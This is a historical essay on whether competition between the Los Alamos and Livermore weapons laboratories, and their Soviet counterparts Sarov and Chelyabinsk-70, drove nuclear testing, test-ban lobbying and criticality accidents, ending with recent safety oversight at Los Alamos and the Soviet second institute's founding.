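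From 1961 to 1963, Los Alamos had 76 tests and Livermore had 77. Each laboratory had its own areas of the Nevada site. The laboratories may have been matching each other's pace, but officials may instead have simply divided the available test slots evenly between them. If so, the second laboratory changed who did the testing more than how much testing there was.

The number of laboratories can't explain the long-run changes in the rate of US testing, because it stayed at two throughout. Norris and Cochran give averages of 19 tests a year in the 1950s, 43 in the 1960s, 23 in the 1970s and 17 in the 1980s. Comparing countries doesn't settle the matter either, because the countries with two laboratories, the United States and the Soviet Union, tested the most but also had by far the largest arsenals. Commonly cited counts give the Soviet Union 715 tests, France 210, and Britain and China 45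 each. France, Britain and China each had one main design establishment.

### The rush before the 1958 moratorium

President Eisenhower announced on 22 August 1958 that the United States would suspend testing from 31 October and invited the Soviet Union to negotiate a ban, according to Time's *A Test-Ban Primer*. Between 12 September and 30 October the laboratories carried out 37 tests in Nevada, including four on the last day. Livermore sponsored 19 and Los Alamos 18.

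The two rival laboratories were to some extent rushing to test what they had before the moratorium, but the Energy Department classes 18 of the 37 tests as safety experiments, the kind needed to check one-point safety. Livermore was then still trying to make its Polaris warhead one-point safe, and the moratorium had no known end, which was a strong reason to do such experiments quickly.

Part of the series was also planned before the deadline was set. The *Memorandum of Conversation with Admiral Strauss* (1958) records that on 17 June Lewis Strauss, by then the AEC's chairman, showed Secretary of State John Foster Dulles a plan for underground tests in Nevada, probably in October. Dulles approved the plan but wanted the United States to remain free to stop testing after that summer's Pacific series.

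A single laboratory facing a ban would also have hurried to test, but with two, twice as many teams could hurry at once. Norris and Cochran attribute the larger rush of 1962, the busiest year of all, to the expectation that a treaty would soon end tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. But the Soviet Union had broken the moratorium the year before with a huge series of tests, and it is hard to imagine an American president not responding.

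### The "clean" bomb

The clearest case of a laboratory lobbying for tests came in June 1957, while American diplomats in London were discussing a temporary halt to testing. The public's main objection was radioactive fallout. On 24 June Strauss brought three physicists to see Eisenhower, none of them from Los Alamos: Ernest Lawrence, Edward Teller and Mark Mills, who headed Livermore's theoretical division.

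*Test Ban* (1957), a newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists, a group concerned with public policy, reports that they told the press the United States could already make a hydrogen bomb with 95 percent less fallout, and that further work would make the fallout "essentially negligible". They strongly implied that this would take another four or five years of tests.

The argument was clever because it turned the main objection to testing into a reason for more of it, and it impressed Eisenhower. At the end of the meeting, he suggested sharing the clean bomb with "the other fellow", meaning the Soviet Union. After leaving the Oval Office, Teller asked an aide to tell the president that this would not be a good idea. Two days later, Eisenhower predicted "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years. Herken's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen* of *Brotherhood of the Bomb* trace the episode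 through official records and private papers.

Herken's notes also describe drawbacks of clean bombs that the president hadn't heard about. Herbert York, Livermore's own director, had calculated that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as a standard one. Livermore's candidate weighed six tons and Los Alamos's more than eight, and neither would fit on the missiles that the country was planning. Even a bomb with no fission would release neutrons that made the surrounding earth, air and water radioactive. Meanwhile, the warhead design that Livermore was offering the Navy for Polaris would produce much more fallout, a tradeoff for its small size.

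In early June, about three weeks before the White House meeting, Norris Bradbury had warned the AEC that making a bomb cleaner inevitably meant giving up yield. Strauss ignored the warning. The government had two laboratories with different views of the clean bomb, but the official who chose the president's visitors chose them all from one side, so having a rival expert was not much help to the president.

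The Los Alamos chapter of the Federation of American Scientists, which had more than 50 members, objected publicly in a July letter to Eisenhower. The members regretted that the three physicists' views might look like an attack on the disarmament talks, and argued that the real choice was between a world with nuclear war and a world without it, rather than between clean and dirty bombs. They wrote as private citizens, and Bradbury's laboratory took no such position.

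The lobbying didn't stop the moratorium. Two days after the White House meeting, at the same news conference where he predicted a clean bomb, Eisenhower said he had qualms but would still seek a test ban under strict conditions. Dulles, who had also listened to the physicists, wrote urging him not to reverse course. The lobbying may have helped delay a halt, since Eisenhower told Japan's prime minister later that year that the security of the free world depended greatly on the knowledge gained from tests. But the London talks had collapsed by then for other reasons, and the AEC and the Pentagon wanted tests regardless of what Livermore said.

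### Where Eisenhower found his second opinion

Eisenhower already had his own doubts about the weapons programme in May 1957, when he asked at a meeting with Strauss whether the work had reached the stage of "overrefining" (*Memorandum of Conference with the President*, 1957). In August he approved the next Pacific test series, Hardtack (*Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss*, 1957).

At that briefing, Strauss defended very large bombs as a way to make up for poor aim. Eisenhower replied that a 40-megaton weapon would do only about half again as much damage as a 10-megaton one. He was using the rule that the reach of a blast grows with the cube root of its yield, so four times the yield reaches about 1.6 times as far. The area destroyed is about 2.5 times as large, so he somewhat understated the damage. Herken sees the influence of the physicist I. I. Rabi in this reply.

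That autumn Rabi argued for a test ban directly to Eisenhower. He said American warheads were better than Soviet ones, which lacked an important feature. If both sides stopped testing, the United States would keep its lead, but if they continued, the Soviets seemed certain to find the missing feature. American monitoring equipment would almost certainly detect any test big enough to correct the defect. Strauss and Rabi clashed over this in the Oval Office.

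In the spring of 1958, a committee of scientists under James Killian, the president's science adviser, reached a similar view. Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical work at wartime Los Alamos, presented its technical case. The committee judged that stopping tests would preserve, for a few years, a technical advantage the country would otherwise lose, but that a halt before Hardtack had no chance of getting past the AEC and the Pentagon.

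Teller, who became Livermore's director that spring, fought to save Hardtack. He had already argued for testing in Life magazine. Mills had died on a trip to the Pacific for the tests, and Teller asked Mills's widow to write to Eisenhower in favour of finishing the series. She did, but she refused his suggestion that she appear on a popular television show, calling it "undignified". Teller was particularly worried that the series would be cancelled before Livermore could test the Polaris warhead. This worry is the most direct evidence that rivalry contributed to the lobbying, because Livermore had won the warhead work on Teller's promise and could not deliver it without tests.

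By the end of July, Teller was offering a compromise. He and Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, sent the AEC's new chairman, John McCone, a proposal for "a limited test moratorium" that began with the public's fear of fallout (U.S. State Department, 1958). Harold Brown, one of the Polaris warhead's designers, later advised McCone from the negotiations that foolproof detection was impossible and that the United States should resume testing, according to the document list in the U.S. State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*.

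By contrast, Lawrence, Livermore's founder, became more open to a test ban. He went to Geneva in the summer of 1958 as one of the American experts discussing how to detect secret tests, and Bethe, who had expected trouble from him, was surprised to find him willing to accept a ban.

### 1963: the directors disagree

The moratorium ended in September 1961. Burr and Montford (2003), of the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, write that pressure for testing on both sides of the Cold War ended it and shaped the treaty that followed. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground.

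When the Senate held hearings on the treaty that month, the two laboratories reportedly took different positions. Bradbury supported ratification. John Foster, Livermore's director, had serious technical reservations, and Teller opposed the treaty, arguing that it would block the tests needed to develop a defence against missiles. Brown, who had left Livermore for a senior post at the Pentagon, supported it, as did York. The senators therefore heard experienced weapons designers disagree in public, which would have been less likely with only one laboratory and one director. They approved the treaty 80 to 19.

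Bradbury's support did little harm to his laboratory, however. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had made their own support conditional on vigorous underground testing and on keeping the weapons laboratories strong. The United States averaged about 45 tests a year from 1964 to 1970, compared with 27 a year from 1953 to 1958.

### 1978: the directors agree

Fifteen years later, President Carter wanted to ban all tests, including underground ones. In June 1978 Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, and Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, met with him together and told him that without tests the country could not be sure its warheads would keep working. During 1978 the United States shortened its proposed ban from one with no end date to one lasting three years, and the negotiations never produced a treaty. Agnew later said that he and Batzel had changed Carter's mind.

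Agnew had reason to overrate his own influence. The Joint Chiefs and James Schlesinger, the energy secretary responsible for both laboratories, also opposed the ban, and relations with the Soviet Union were getting worse. Still, when the president asked Agnew and Batzel about the ban, the most important question for the weapons programme, the two rivals both opposed it.

In August, Bradbury and Carson Mark, both retired from Los Alamos, and the physicist Richard Garwin gave Carter a different answer. They wrote to him that regular inspection and careful rebuilding could keep the existing weapons reliable without nuclear tests. Ray Kidder's review at Livermore, which Congress had to request, reached much the same conclusion nine years later.

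In 1963 the laboratories could disagree about where to test because both would go on testing, but in 1978 the question was whether to test at all. Although the two laboratories competed for warhead assignments, both needed the test site, and competition doesn't correct a bias that both competitors share. The earlier arithmetic about independent attempts also applies to advice, so if the two directors would have given the same answer whatever the evidence, the second director's advice added no information.

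### Other reasons to test

Many tests answered military requests, so the laboratories were not responsible for all of this testing. The Energy Department's list gives a purpose for each of 1,149 explosions, which outnumber the tests because some tests included several. One hundred were weapons-effects tests, which the Defense Department usually ran to learn what a nuclear explosion does to ships, missiles or satellites.

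Bradbury thought the military had too much say. In January 1958 he complained to the AEC that the armed services would once not have dreamed of telling Los Alamos what size or shape of bomb to make, but that the laboratory now received "instructions". He feared it would end up like a car company, boasting every year of fantastic improvements when "only the fenders have been changed". His complaint fits poorly with the claim that a rival drove him to test, although the armed services could give instructions more easily once they had a second laboratory to turn to.

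Livermore did find one new reason for tests. Project Plowshare tried to use nuclear explosions for peaceful work such as digging harbours. Teller and Strauss had talked of blowing a hole in the mountains around Los Angeles to let out the smog. Livermore sponsored all six of the Plowshare tests up to February 1964, including one that moved 12 million tons of earth. But the programme held only 27 tests before the government ended it in 1975, so it hardly changed the total number of tests.

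### The laboratories' reply

The laboratories could answer the charge that they tested to stay in business by pointing to the real faults that tests had found. The Polaris warhead and Los Alamos's W52 both went into service with untested changes, and both turned out to be defective. The National Academies committee adds that many tests were experiments with new ideas, that a number of designs did not perform as expected, and that the results improved the computer models of warheads already in service. A test also showed whether a design worked, and the designer's colleagues could not dispute the result.

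This is a good argument for some tests, but not for a thousand. The Energy Department's six categories don't separate checks on existing warheads from the development of new ones, and 890 of the 1,149 explosions fall under the broad heading "weapons related". The list that Livermore's managers gave Congress in 1987 contained 15 designs that had needed further nuclear tests after entering service. Even if each needed ten, a generous guess, they would account for about one test in seven. Most of the rest were for developing new weapons, whose number depended on what the services ordered and what the laboratories persuaded them to order.

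The laboratories took the two defective warheads as proof that a moratorium is dangerous, but the defects are equally good evidence that it is dangerous to change a warhead during one.

### The halt of 1992

The last American test took place in September 1992. The Energy Department's history describes the halt that followed as a moratorium that President George H. W. Bush announced on 2 October, while Norris and Cochran attribute it to Congress. Congress was more responsible, because it attached the halt to a large spending bill, which Bush signed even though he opposed the halt. The law stopped testing for nine months, then allowed up to fifteen more tests, mainly for safety and reliability, and banned them after September 1996 unless another country tested.

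The United States never conducted those fifteen tests. President Clinton extended the moratorium in July 1993 and again in 1994. In September 1996 he signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear test explosions. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, so the United States is not legally bound by it.

The laboratories had not planned for a halt in testing. In 1986, work began in Nevada on a building where both would assemble test devices. It cost about $98 million, and its planners had expected two dozen or more tests a year. In 1993, when there were no tests, the Nevada site still had nearly 6,900 workers and a budget of about $450 million.

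The two rival laboratories could not keep nuclear testing going once political support for it fell. The Soviet Union had collapsed, Russia had stopped testing, and the armed services were ordering no new warheads. The government then paid both laboratories to maintain the stockpile without nuclear tests. This probably did more to quiet their opposition to the halt than any argument about reliability, because their budgets no longer depended on testing.

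### The argument since October 2025

On 30 October 2025, President Trump wrote that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His meaning was unclear, because the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, runs the Nevada test site, and other countries had recently been testing missiles, which the United States also does regularly. A few days later Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said the planned tests would involve parts of a weapon but no nuclear explosion. President Putin nevertheless told Russian officials to draft proposals for possible preparations for Russian nuclear tests.

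In February 2026 the State Department accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test in June 2020, which China denied. If the charge is true, it strengthens the argument that the moratorium is one-sided. Some of Trump's supporters had been arguing for testing well before that. Robert O'Brien, one of his former national security advisers, argued in 2024 that the United States should resume real-world tests of new weapons instead of relying only on computer models.

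This time politicians, rather than either laboratory, led the public push for new tests. Opponents point out that the United States has data from more than a thousand tests and China from 45, so China would learn far more if everyone resumed testing. Rabi made almost the same argument to Eisenhower about the Soviet Union in 1957.

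## Criticality accidents before and after the second laboratory

The laboratories remained dangerous after the test site closed because people there handled plutonium and enriched uranium every working day. A mistake with either can start a nuclear chain reaction in an ordinary workroom, which is called a criticality accident. If competition made people careless, these accidents are a good place to look for the harm, because investigators have described them in unusual detail.

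### How a chain reaction starts by accident

When an atom of plutonium or enriched uranium splits, it gives off energy and two or three neutrons, which can split other atoms. The metal is critical when each split causes, on average, one more. In a small piece, most neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. Fewer escape if there is more metal, if its shape is rounder, or if something nearby, such as water or a human body, bounces neutrons back. A person who leans over the metal can therefore be enough to make it critical.

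Fission releases almost all its neutrons at once. Fewer than one in a hundred come out seconds later, and operators can control a reactor only because its reaction depends on those late neutrons. If the instant neutrons can keep the reaction going alone, the power may multiply many times over in a thousandth of a second, too fast for anyone to respond.

The burst usually stops on its own, because heat makes the metal expand or fills a liquid with bubbles. In 1957 a burst at Los Alamos ruined a uranium assembly and released about as much energy as 1.7 pounds of high explosive, nearly all of it as heat. The deaths come from radiation. Without treatment, a sudden dose of roughly 400 to 500 rem (an older unit of radiation dose) kills about half the people who receive it. Somebody at arm's length can receive several times that dose in less than a second, although death may take hours or weeks.

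### Sixty accidents

The main record is *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (2000), by McLaughlin, Monahan and other American and Russian specialists. It describes 60 accidents, 22 of them in plants where workers dissolve, purify or shape nuclear material without intending it to go critical. Thirteen of the 22 were in Russia, seven in the United States, and one each in Britain and Japan. These 22 accidents killed nine people.

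The other 38 accidents killed 12 people. They happened in research reactors or in critical experiments, in which scientists deliberately bring material close to critical to measure it. The four American and Soviet weapons design laboratories account for 18 of the 60 accidents and six of the 21 deaths. Sarov was the first Soviet laboratory, and Chelyabinsk-70, which opened in 1955, was the second.

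| Laboratory | Accidents before it had a rival at home | Deaths | Accidents afterwards | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 7 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Livermore | – | – | 1 | 0 |
| Sarov | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Chelyabinsk-70 | – | – | 1 | 2 |

These counts may be too low. Nineteen of the Russian accidents were not included until the 2000 edition, after the Cold War had ended and Russian specialists could share their notes. An AEC table, *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970*, includes a harmless event at Los Alamos in May 1967 that the review leaves out.

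### Los Alamos, 1945 and 1946: work by hand

On 21 August 1945, six days after Japan announced its surrender, a 24-year-old physicist named Harry Daghlian was stacking heavy metal bricks around a plutonium sphere. The bricks reflected neutrons, and he wanted to know how many would bring the sphere close to critical. His counters showed that the last brick would make the assembly supercritical. As he drew his hand back, the brick slipped and fell onto the middle of the stack. He knocked it away and took the stack apart, but he had received about 510 rem, and he died the following month. A guard in the building received about 50 rem.

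In *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents*, Malenfant (1996) described the laboratory's first accidents half a century later, as if for a modern safety bulletin. He found that Daghlian's death produced one new rule, against doing hazardous experiments alone. According to Paxton (1981), in *Thirty-Five Years at Pajarito Canyon Site*, the laboratory still did urgent experiments by hand.

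Louis Slotin, a Canadian physicist, was obeying the new rule on 21 May 1946, since seven other people were in the room. A colleague who was due to take over some experiments had asked for a demonstration. Raemer Schreiber, who was there preparing material for that summer's tests in the Pacific, described the scene a week later in a report that Malenfant reprints. Slotin offered to do the experiment "in about two minutes". Schreiber joked that he would leave if it took two minutes but stay if it took half an hour.

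Slotin lowered a metal half-shell over the same plutonium sphere that had killed Daghlian, holding one edge up with the tip of a screwdriver. The shell slipped. Schreiber saw a blue flash and felt a wave of heat. Slotin threw the shell off almost immediately, which stopped the reaction, but he had received about 2,100 rem and died nine days later. The other seven people in the room survived, and the highest dose among them was 360 rem.

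Schreiber insisted that Slotin had not been criminally negligent, because the monitors were running and the observers had agreed to the procedure by keeping silent. Malenfant blames management, which had not required safety devices or written procedures even after Daghlian's death. Both judgments are broadly consistent with the fact that a room full of experts had let a respected colleague improvise.

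This time the laboratory banned hand assembly and rushed to finish a remote-control building, which opened in 1947 with its control room a quarter of a mile away. Staff still made errors, but no one was hurt. In April 1952 two people independently made the same arithmetic mistake, and nobody drew the graph that the regulations required. The uranium went critical, but none of the staff received any radiation.

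### Los Alamos, 1958: an inventory before the holiday

Remote control protected the experimenters, but the chemical workers who recovered plutonium from scrap still stood next to their tanks. Cecil Kelley, a 38-year-old operator, was one of them. On 30 December 1958, the last working day before the New Year holiday, his plant was emptying and cleaning every vessel for its annual inventory.

Workers had washed plutonium-rich solids out of two vessels into a third that held weak solutions, and then moved most of what was left into a large mixing tank. The procedures required them to send solids from each vessel separately to a filter, where staff would sample them. Past experience suggested that the solutions should have contained about 100 grams of plutonium in all. The solids had added about 3.4 kilograms.

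Kelley was looking through a window in the top of the tank when he switched on the stirrer. The stirring changed the shape of the liquid, which went critical. The shock knocked him off a small ladder, and he ran outside calling that he was "burning up". Two colleagues, apparently suspecting an acid burn, helped him to a shower. He had received roughly 12,000 rem and died about 35 hours later. The colleagues received 134 and 53 rem and went on working at the plant.

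*Nuclear-Critical Accident at the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory on December 30, 1958* (Paxton, Baker and colleagues, 1959), the report of an investigation for the laboratory, found that a safety review of the whole plant had finished only a month before the accident. Planners already meant to replace the large tanks with narrower ones, which make it much harder for liquid to go critical, but not until June and July 1959. Until then, the plant would depend on workers following procedures, as it had for seven and a half years.

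After Kelley's death, the laboratory installed safer vessels and reopened the plant in about six weeks. It also blocked unnecessary pipes between tanks, added radiation alarms and taught operators what a criticality accident is. The speed of the work suggests that the laboratory had chosen the summer date more because of its priorities than because of engineering limits.

Nothing in the investigation connects those priorities with Livermore. The testing moratorium was two months old, and the plant recycled scrap instead of competing for warheads. The investigators traced the build-up of material partly to an accounting rule that required staff to balance some plutonium accounts before processing material from others. An inventory had also preceded an accident at the Oak Ridge uranium factory that June, in which eight people received significant radiation doses.

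### March 1963: Sarov and Livermore

Two weapons laboratories had accidents fifteen days apart in 1963. At Sarov on 11 March, the head of an experimental facility and his operations engineer were adjusting a machine that raised one half of a plutonium assembly towards the other. They had left the plutonium in place, fitted unauthorised attachments, and skipped preliminary measurements that the rules required them to make on a different machine. The detectors that should have triggered an automatic shutdown were off. The halves closed, and the two men saw a flash. They received about 370 and 550 rem and developed radiation sickness, but both survived for decades, and the machine stayed in service.

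Livermore's accident happened around midnight on 25 March, as Kathren describes in *The 1963 Livermore Criticality Accident Revisited*. The staff were raising a uranium cylinder in steps by remote control into a set of uranium rings inside a shielded vault. The first seven steps went normally. The cylinder was probably slightly off centre and lifted some of the rings with it, and after the eighth step those rings dropped into place. Some of the uranium melted and some burned.

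The Livermore burst was more than a hundred times as large as the one that killed Slotin, but nobody received more than 0.12 rem. The AEC put the damage at $94,881. *Health Physics Following a Nuclear Excursion* credits the design of the vault for the staff's return to the rest of the building after six days. Investigators did not find that anyone had broken a rule.

Livermore opened six years after Los Alamos gave up hand assembly, so its staff never had to learn that lesson themselves. The experimenters at Sarov also had a control room behind thick concrete, but they were working beside the machine when it closed.

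### Chelyabinsk-70, 1968, and Sarov, 1997

The worst accident at any of the four laboratories happened on the evening of Friday, 5 April 1968. Two specialists at Chelyabinsk-70 had stayed after hours to repeat that day's experiment with one change, a plastic ball inside the uranium. The senior man expected the ball to make little difference, although a basic rule was to assume that any unmeasured system was critical. He also forgot to move the lower part of the assembly back to its safe position.

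Somebody had also switched off the instrument that would have warned them, the control room was empty although the rules required a third specialist there, and nobody had told the radiation safety officer about the evening's work. As they lowered the top half into place, the uranium went critical. The junior man died three days later and the senior man after 54 days. Both men had theatre tickets for that evening, and investigators blamed overconfidence, haste and weak supervision.

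On 17 June 1997 an experienced researcher at Sarov was working alone, without the required paperwork, to rebuild an assembly that colleagues had used safely in 1972. He miscopied one dimension from the old logbook. A copper shell slipped from his hands onto the uranium, much as Daghlian's brick had slipped in 1945. He received about ten times a usually fatal dose and died within three days. The assembly kept reacting for almost a week until a remotely operated gripper pulled it apart. Sarov then stopped experiments on the machine to improve its safety.

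### Did rivalry play a part?

Criticality accidents at Los Alamos did not become more common after the second laboratory, Livermore, opened. If competition between laboratories caused accidents, they should have. Los Alamos had seven from the beginning of 1945 to August 1952, six in the next ten years, and at most one more in the rest of the century. At a constant rate over the first two periods, between five and six of the first thirteen would have come before Livermore opened. Seven did, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

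The investigations did not identify competition as a cause either. Daghlian and Slotin died before Los Alamos had an American rival. Wartime habits explain their accidents better, since Los Alamos had spent the war getting quick results from small groups of people who trusted each other's skill. The same confidence was present in the 1997 accident at Sarov, long after the war and the race in weapons tests had ended.

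Pressure to produce is another explanation. McLaughlin and colleagues note that most of the plant accidents happened in the peak years of the Cold War, when high output seemed to matter most. Before their first accident, Soviet plants used mostly large vessels of unsafe shape because those processed more plutonium. At least one death happened because a supervisor wanted to fix a problem before management found out, a failure of safety culture that can occur without a rival laboratory.

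The second laboratory might have added to this pressure indirectly, with more designs leading to more warheads and so to more plutonium passing through tanks. This is plausible, and investigators would probably not mention it in the accident reports, because they look at valves and procedures and seldom at why the country wanted so much plutonium.

The later decline in accidents counts against the view that rivalry made them more likely. Around 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union each had about one accident a year at their plants. From the mid-1960s, the rate fell to about one every ten years, although Los Alamos and Livermore kept competing to design warheads for the next two decades. McLaughlin and colleagues attribute the decline to safer vessels, written standards, specialist criticality staff and more attention from managers. These measures could have outweighed any risk that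 rivalry added.

There were too few accidents to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. If competition had made accidents 50% more likely, there might have been six over ten years instead of four, a difference nobody could distinguish from luck. After 1952, Los Alamos had six accidents and Livermore had one, but Los Alamos did far more of this work. One of its uranium assemblies alone produced about a thousand deliberate bursts. Comparing the laboratories' safety would require counting their experiments and near misses as well as their accidents.

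### How Los Alamos lost its specialists

One near miss at Los Alamos had larger consequences than most of the accidents. In August 2011 technicians in the laboratory's plutonium building, PF-4, set eight plutonium rods side by side on a table to photograph them. A supervisor came back from lunch, saw the danger and told a technician to move the rods apart. This was also a mistake, because hands reflect neutrons and the rules called for everyone to leave. A more senior official let others in the room keep working.

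Nobody was hurt. Nearly all the engineers responsible for preventing criticality accidents then quit, according to *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (Malone, 2017), written for the Center for Public Integrity, a group of investigative journalists. The engineers were frustrated by sloppy work and by managers who they thought put profit ahead of safety.

The resignations alarmed officials in Washington. Neile Miller was then acting head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that now runs nuclear weapons work. She called the laboratory's director and recommended shutting down the plutonium operations immediately, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing*. Work stopped in 2013. Managers expected a short pause, but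 parts of the building stayed shut for nearly four years.

Specialists were hard to replace. A later Las Vegas Review-Journal article from the same investigation reported that Los Alamos needed 27 fully qualified criticality engineers and had 10. In the Energy Department's review of 24 nuclear sites for 2016, Los Alamos was the only one that failed to meet expectations. It had broken the industry's criticality rules three times as often as the other 23 sites combined. *'Criticality safety event' occurred at LANL's plutonium facility* (Oswald, 2017) reported another breach after work resumed. The laboratory responded by pausing operations and disqualifying some of the workers.

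The engineers' complaint about profit matters because the contract had changed. The University of California had run Los Alamos since the war, but in 2006 a private consortium that included the university took over for a larger fee. Federal officials proposed fining the laboratory more than half a million dollars for its safety record, then dropped the idea. An internal Los Alamos estimate found that the shutdown cost the government up to $1.36 million a day, more than the entire proposed fine. Scientific American's *Nuclear Weapons Site Alarms Shut Off, Scientists Inhale Uranium* reports that several contractors earned tens of millions of dollars in profit, or won new contracts, after serious lapses.

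Weak penalties probably made the problem last longer, but they are unlikely to have caused it. Official criticism of criticality safety at Los Alamos dates back to at least 2005, before the consortium took over, and Daghlian, Slotin and Kelley all died while the university ran the laboratory.

Los Alamos was the only place in the country that could make new plutonium cores, known as pits, for warheads, so Livermore was not a competitor here. The lack of another site made the shutdown very expensive, which gives managers a reason to avoid the next one.

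Safety did improve. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) states that the United States has not had a criticality accident since 1978 and that the last one reported anywhere was in 1999. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2021) reported that an Energy Department review still found deficiencies in criticality controls, but none that posed a credible risk of an accident, because other controls and wide margins remained.

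### More pits, fewer overseers

Production pressure has since returned. The government wants many more pits, from Los Alamos and from a larger plant it plans to open in South Carolina. Defense Daily reported that the company that now runs Los Alamos began moving the plutonium building to round-the-clock work in April 2025.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal agency, keeps inspectors at the laboratory. In August 2025 its staff published a *Review of the Los Alamos Plutonium Facility Documented Safety Analysis*. The campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, in *LANL Prioritizes Plutonium "Pit" Bomb Core Production Over Safety*, quotes the review's finding that many upgrades to safety systems were late because of "inconsistent funding and other reasons". The staff urged the department to consider giving such projects priority.

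The board should have five members, but by late October 2025 it had one, as Shetty (2025) reported in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*. The NNSA's local office is also short-staffed. According to the board's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026) for the last week of May, the office had about 75 percent of its planned staff and expected to lose several more people, many of them in safety oversight. The staffing plan also did not account for the faster pace of work, so the real shortage was worse.

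On 15 June 2026, a fire broke out at the Los Alamos plutonium facility in a glovebox, a sealed case with built-in gloves for handling dangerous material, during a test without nuclear material. Horwath (2026) reports in *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* that the board called it the fourth preventable glovebox fire since 2023, and that federal officials acknowledged that most gloveboxes in the building lack the automatic fire suppression they should have. The board also complained that the department was denying or limiting its access while production was rising, according to Nuclear Newswire's *Fire in glovebox at LANL plutonium facility sparks safety discussion* (2026).

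Spaulding and Asplund (2026) argue in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* that the NNSA is cutting corners on safety to replace pits that do not need replacing. Fires and staff shortages are not criticality accidents, and better-designed equipment makes a repeat of 1958 much less likely. But the plants' safety record improved partly because of specialists and attentive managers, and the laboratory has quickly lost specialists before.

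Some habits on the shop floor seem to have changed since 2011, when staff moved the rods before reporting the problem. In February 2026, workers removing an old cutting tool from a glovebox found unexpected plutonium fragments underneath it. Inspectors watching them recorded in the board's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending February 13, 2026* (2026) that the workers stopped and reported the problem before anyone moved the material.

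## The Soviet Union's second weapons laboratory

Sarov and Chelyabinsk-70, whose accidents closely resembled those at Los Alamos, were also rivals. From 1955 the Soviet Union had two institutes designing nuclear warheads, but no elected Congress to supervise them and no free press to report their quarrels. This makes them a useful comparison, because rivalry is a plausible cause of behavior that the Soviet and American laboratories shared, while the political system may better explain their differences.

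### A double for Sarov

In 1946, Soviet bomb design moved to Sarov, a former monastery town about 400 kilometres from Moscow. The institute there went by several code names, including KB-11 and Arzamas-16. The physicist Yuli Khariton was its scientific head until 1992.

On 26 March 1954 the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet, told the nuclear ministry to propose a new institute and a place to put it. *Во главе науки ядерного центра на Урале* (Водолага, Волошин and Кузнецов, 2020), a history of the Urals centre's scientific leaders, cites the decree from a published collection of archive documents. The ministers wanted a *dublyor*, or double, of KB-11. Russians also use the word for an actor's understudy or a cosmonaut's backup, so the plan sounds more like insurance than competition.

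Avraami Zavenyagin, the minister responsible, signed the founding order on 5 April 1955. Scientific Russia's *В 1955 году основан Российский федеральный ядерный центр* quotes the institute's mission, which was to develop atomic and hydrogen weapons and train more designers, and did not include competing with Sarov. The chosen site was in the Urals, about 1,100 kilometres east of Sarov, so the new institute might have survived an attack that destroyed the old one.

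People often explain the founding with the saying that a second cat keeps the first one awake. The saying is hard to trace to any speaker or document, so it is poor evidence of what ministers wanted in 1954, though it may well describe what the rivalry became.

About a third of Sarov's scientists moved to the Urals, according to *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production* (1993), a study for the Natural Resources Defense Council. Kirill Shchelkin, Khariton's deputy, had argued for the new institute and became its scientific head and chief designer. The Soviet ministry thus let Sarov lose staff to a second laboratory, as Gordon Dean and Norris Bradbury had feared would happen to Los Alamos. Livermore got its first staff from Berkeley so that Los Alamos would lose nobody.

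The new laboratory's staff began work in a lakeside sanatorium that had since been a hospital and then a prison laboratory, where scientists taken from Germany studied the effects of radiation on heredity. The genetics research ended to make room for weapons work. By 1958 the institute had outgrown the site and was moving to a larger one nearby.

Like Livermore, the second Soviet laboratory came too late to contribute much to the weapon that had made a new laboratory seem urgent. Sarov tested the first Soviet two-stage hydrogen bomb, the kind that Teller and Ulam had made feasible in America, on 22 November 1955, less than eight months after Zavenyagin's order. Sarov did have some internal competition, because it had run two theory departments since 1950, and people from both contributed to the bomb's design.

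### Was Livermore the model?

The 1993 study notes that the founding of Chelyabinsk-70 "parallels" that of Livermore. Americans made this comparison almost forty years later, so it doesn't show what anyone in Moscow was thinking at the time.

Copying the United States would have been in character for the Soviet Union. Khariton acknowledged that the first Soviet bomb was a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. In PIR Center's *Интервью с А.К. Чернышевым* (2023), Alexander Chernyshev, a deputy scientific head at Sarov, says Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to reproduce an American bomber down to the last nut and bolt, and refused his offer to make a better one.

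But in March 1954 there was not much at Livermore to copy. Its first designs had failed, and its fission designs did not begin to work until the following year. The Soviet aircraft industry also had a long tradition of making separate design bureaus compete, so the ministry did not need an American example. Officials in Moscow probably knew that a second American laboratory existed, but it is unclear whether this influenced them, and the evidence is too weak to say that they copied it.

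The Russian series of declassified papers on the atomic project, which Chernyshev (2025) praises, consists of twelve books published between 1998 and 2010 and covers only the years 1930 to 1955. The founding of Chelyabinsk-70 is therefore documented in the archives, but most of what outsiders know about the later rivalry comes from memoirs, interviews and histories by the institutes' own staff. *Без права на ошибку* (Капустин, Воронов and Голубев, 2015), for example, is a history of Chelyabinsk-70's test division compiled from the recollections of people who had worked in it.

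Those recollections come from people with loyalties. In *Trinity at Dubna*, Reed and Kramish (1996) describe a reunion of Soviet bomb veterans at which people kept interrupting the formal talks to shout "No, we did that first!"

### Who designed what, and who chose

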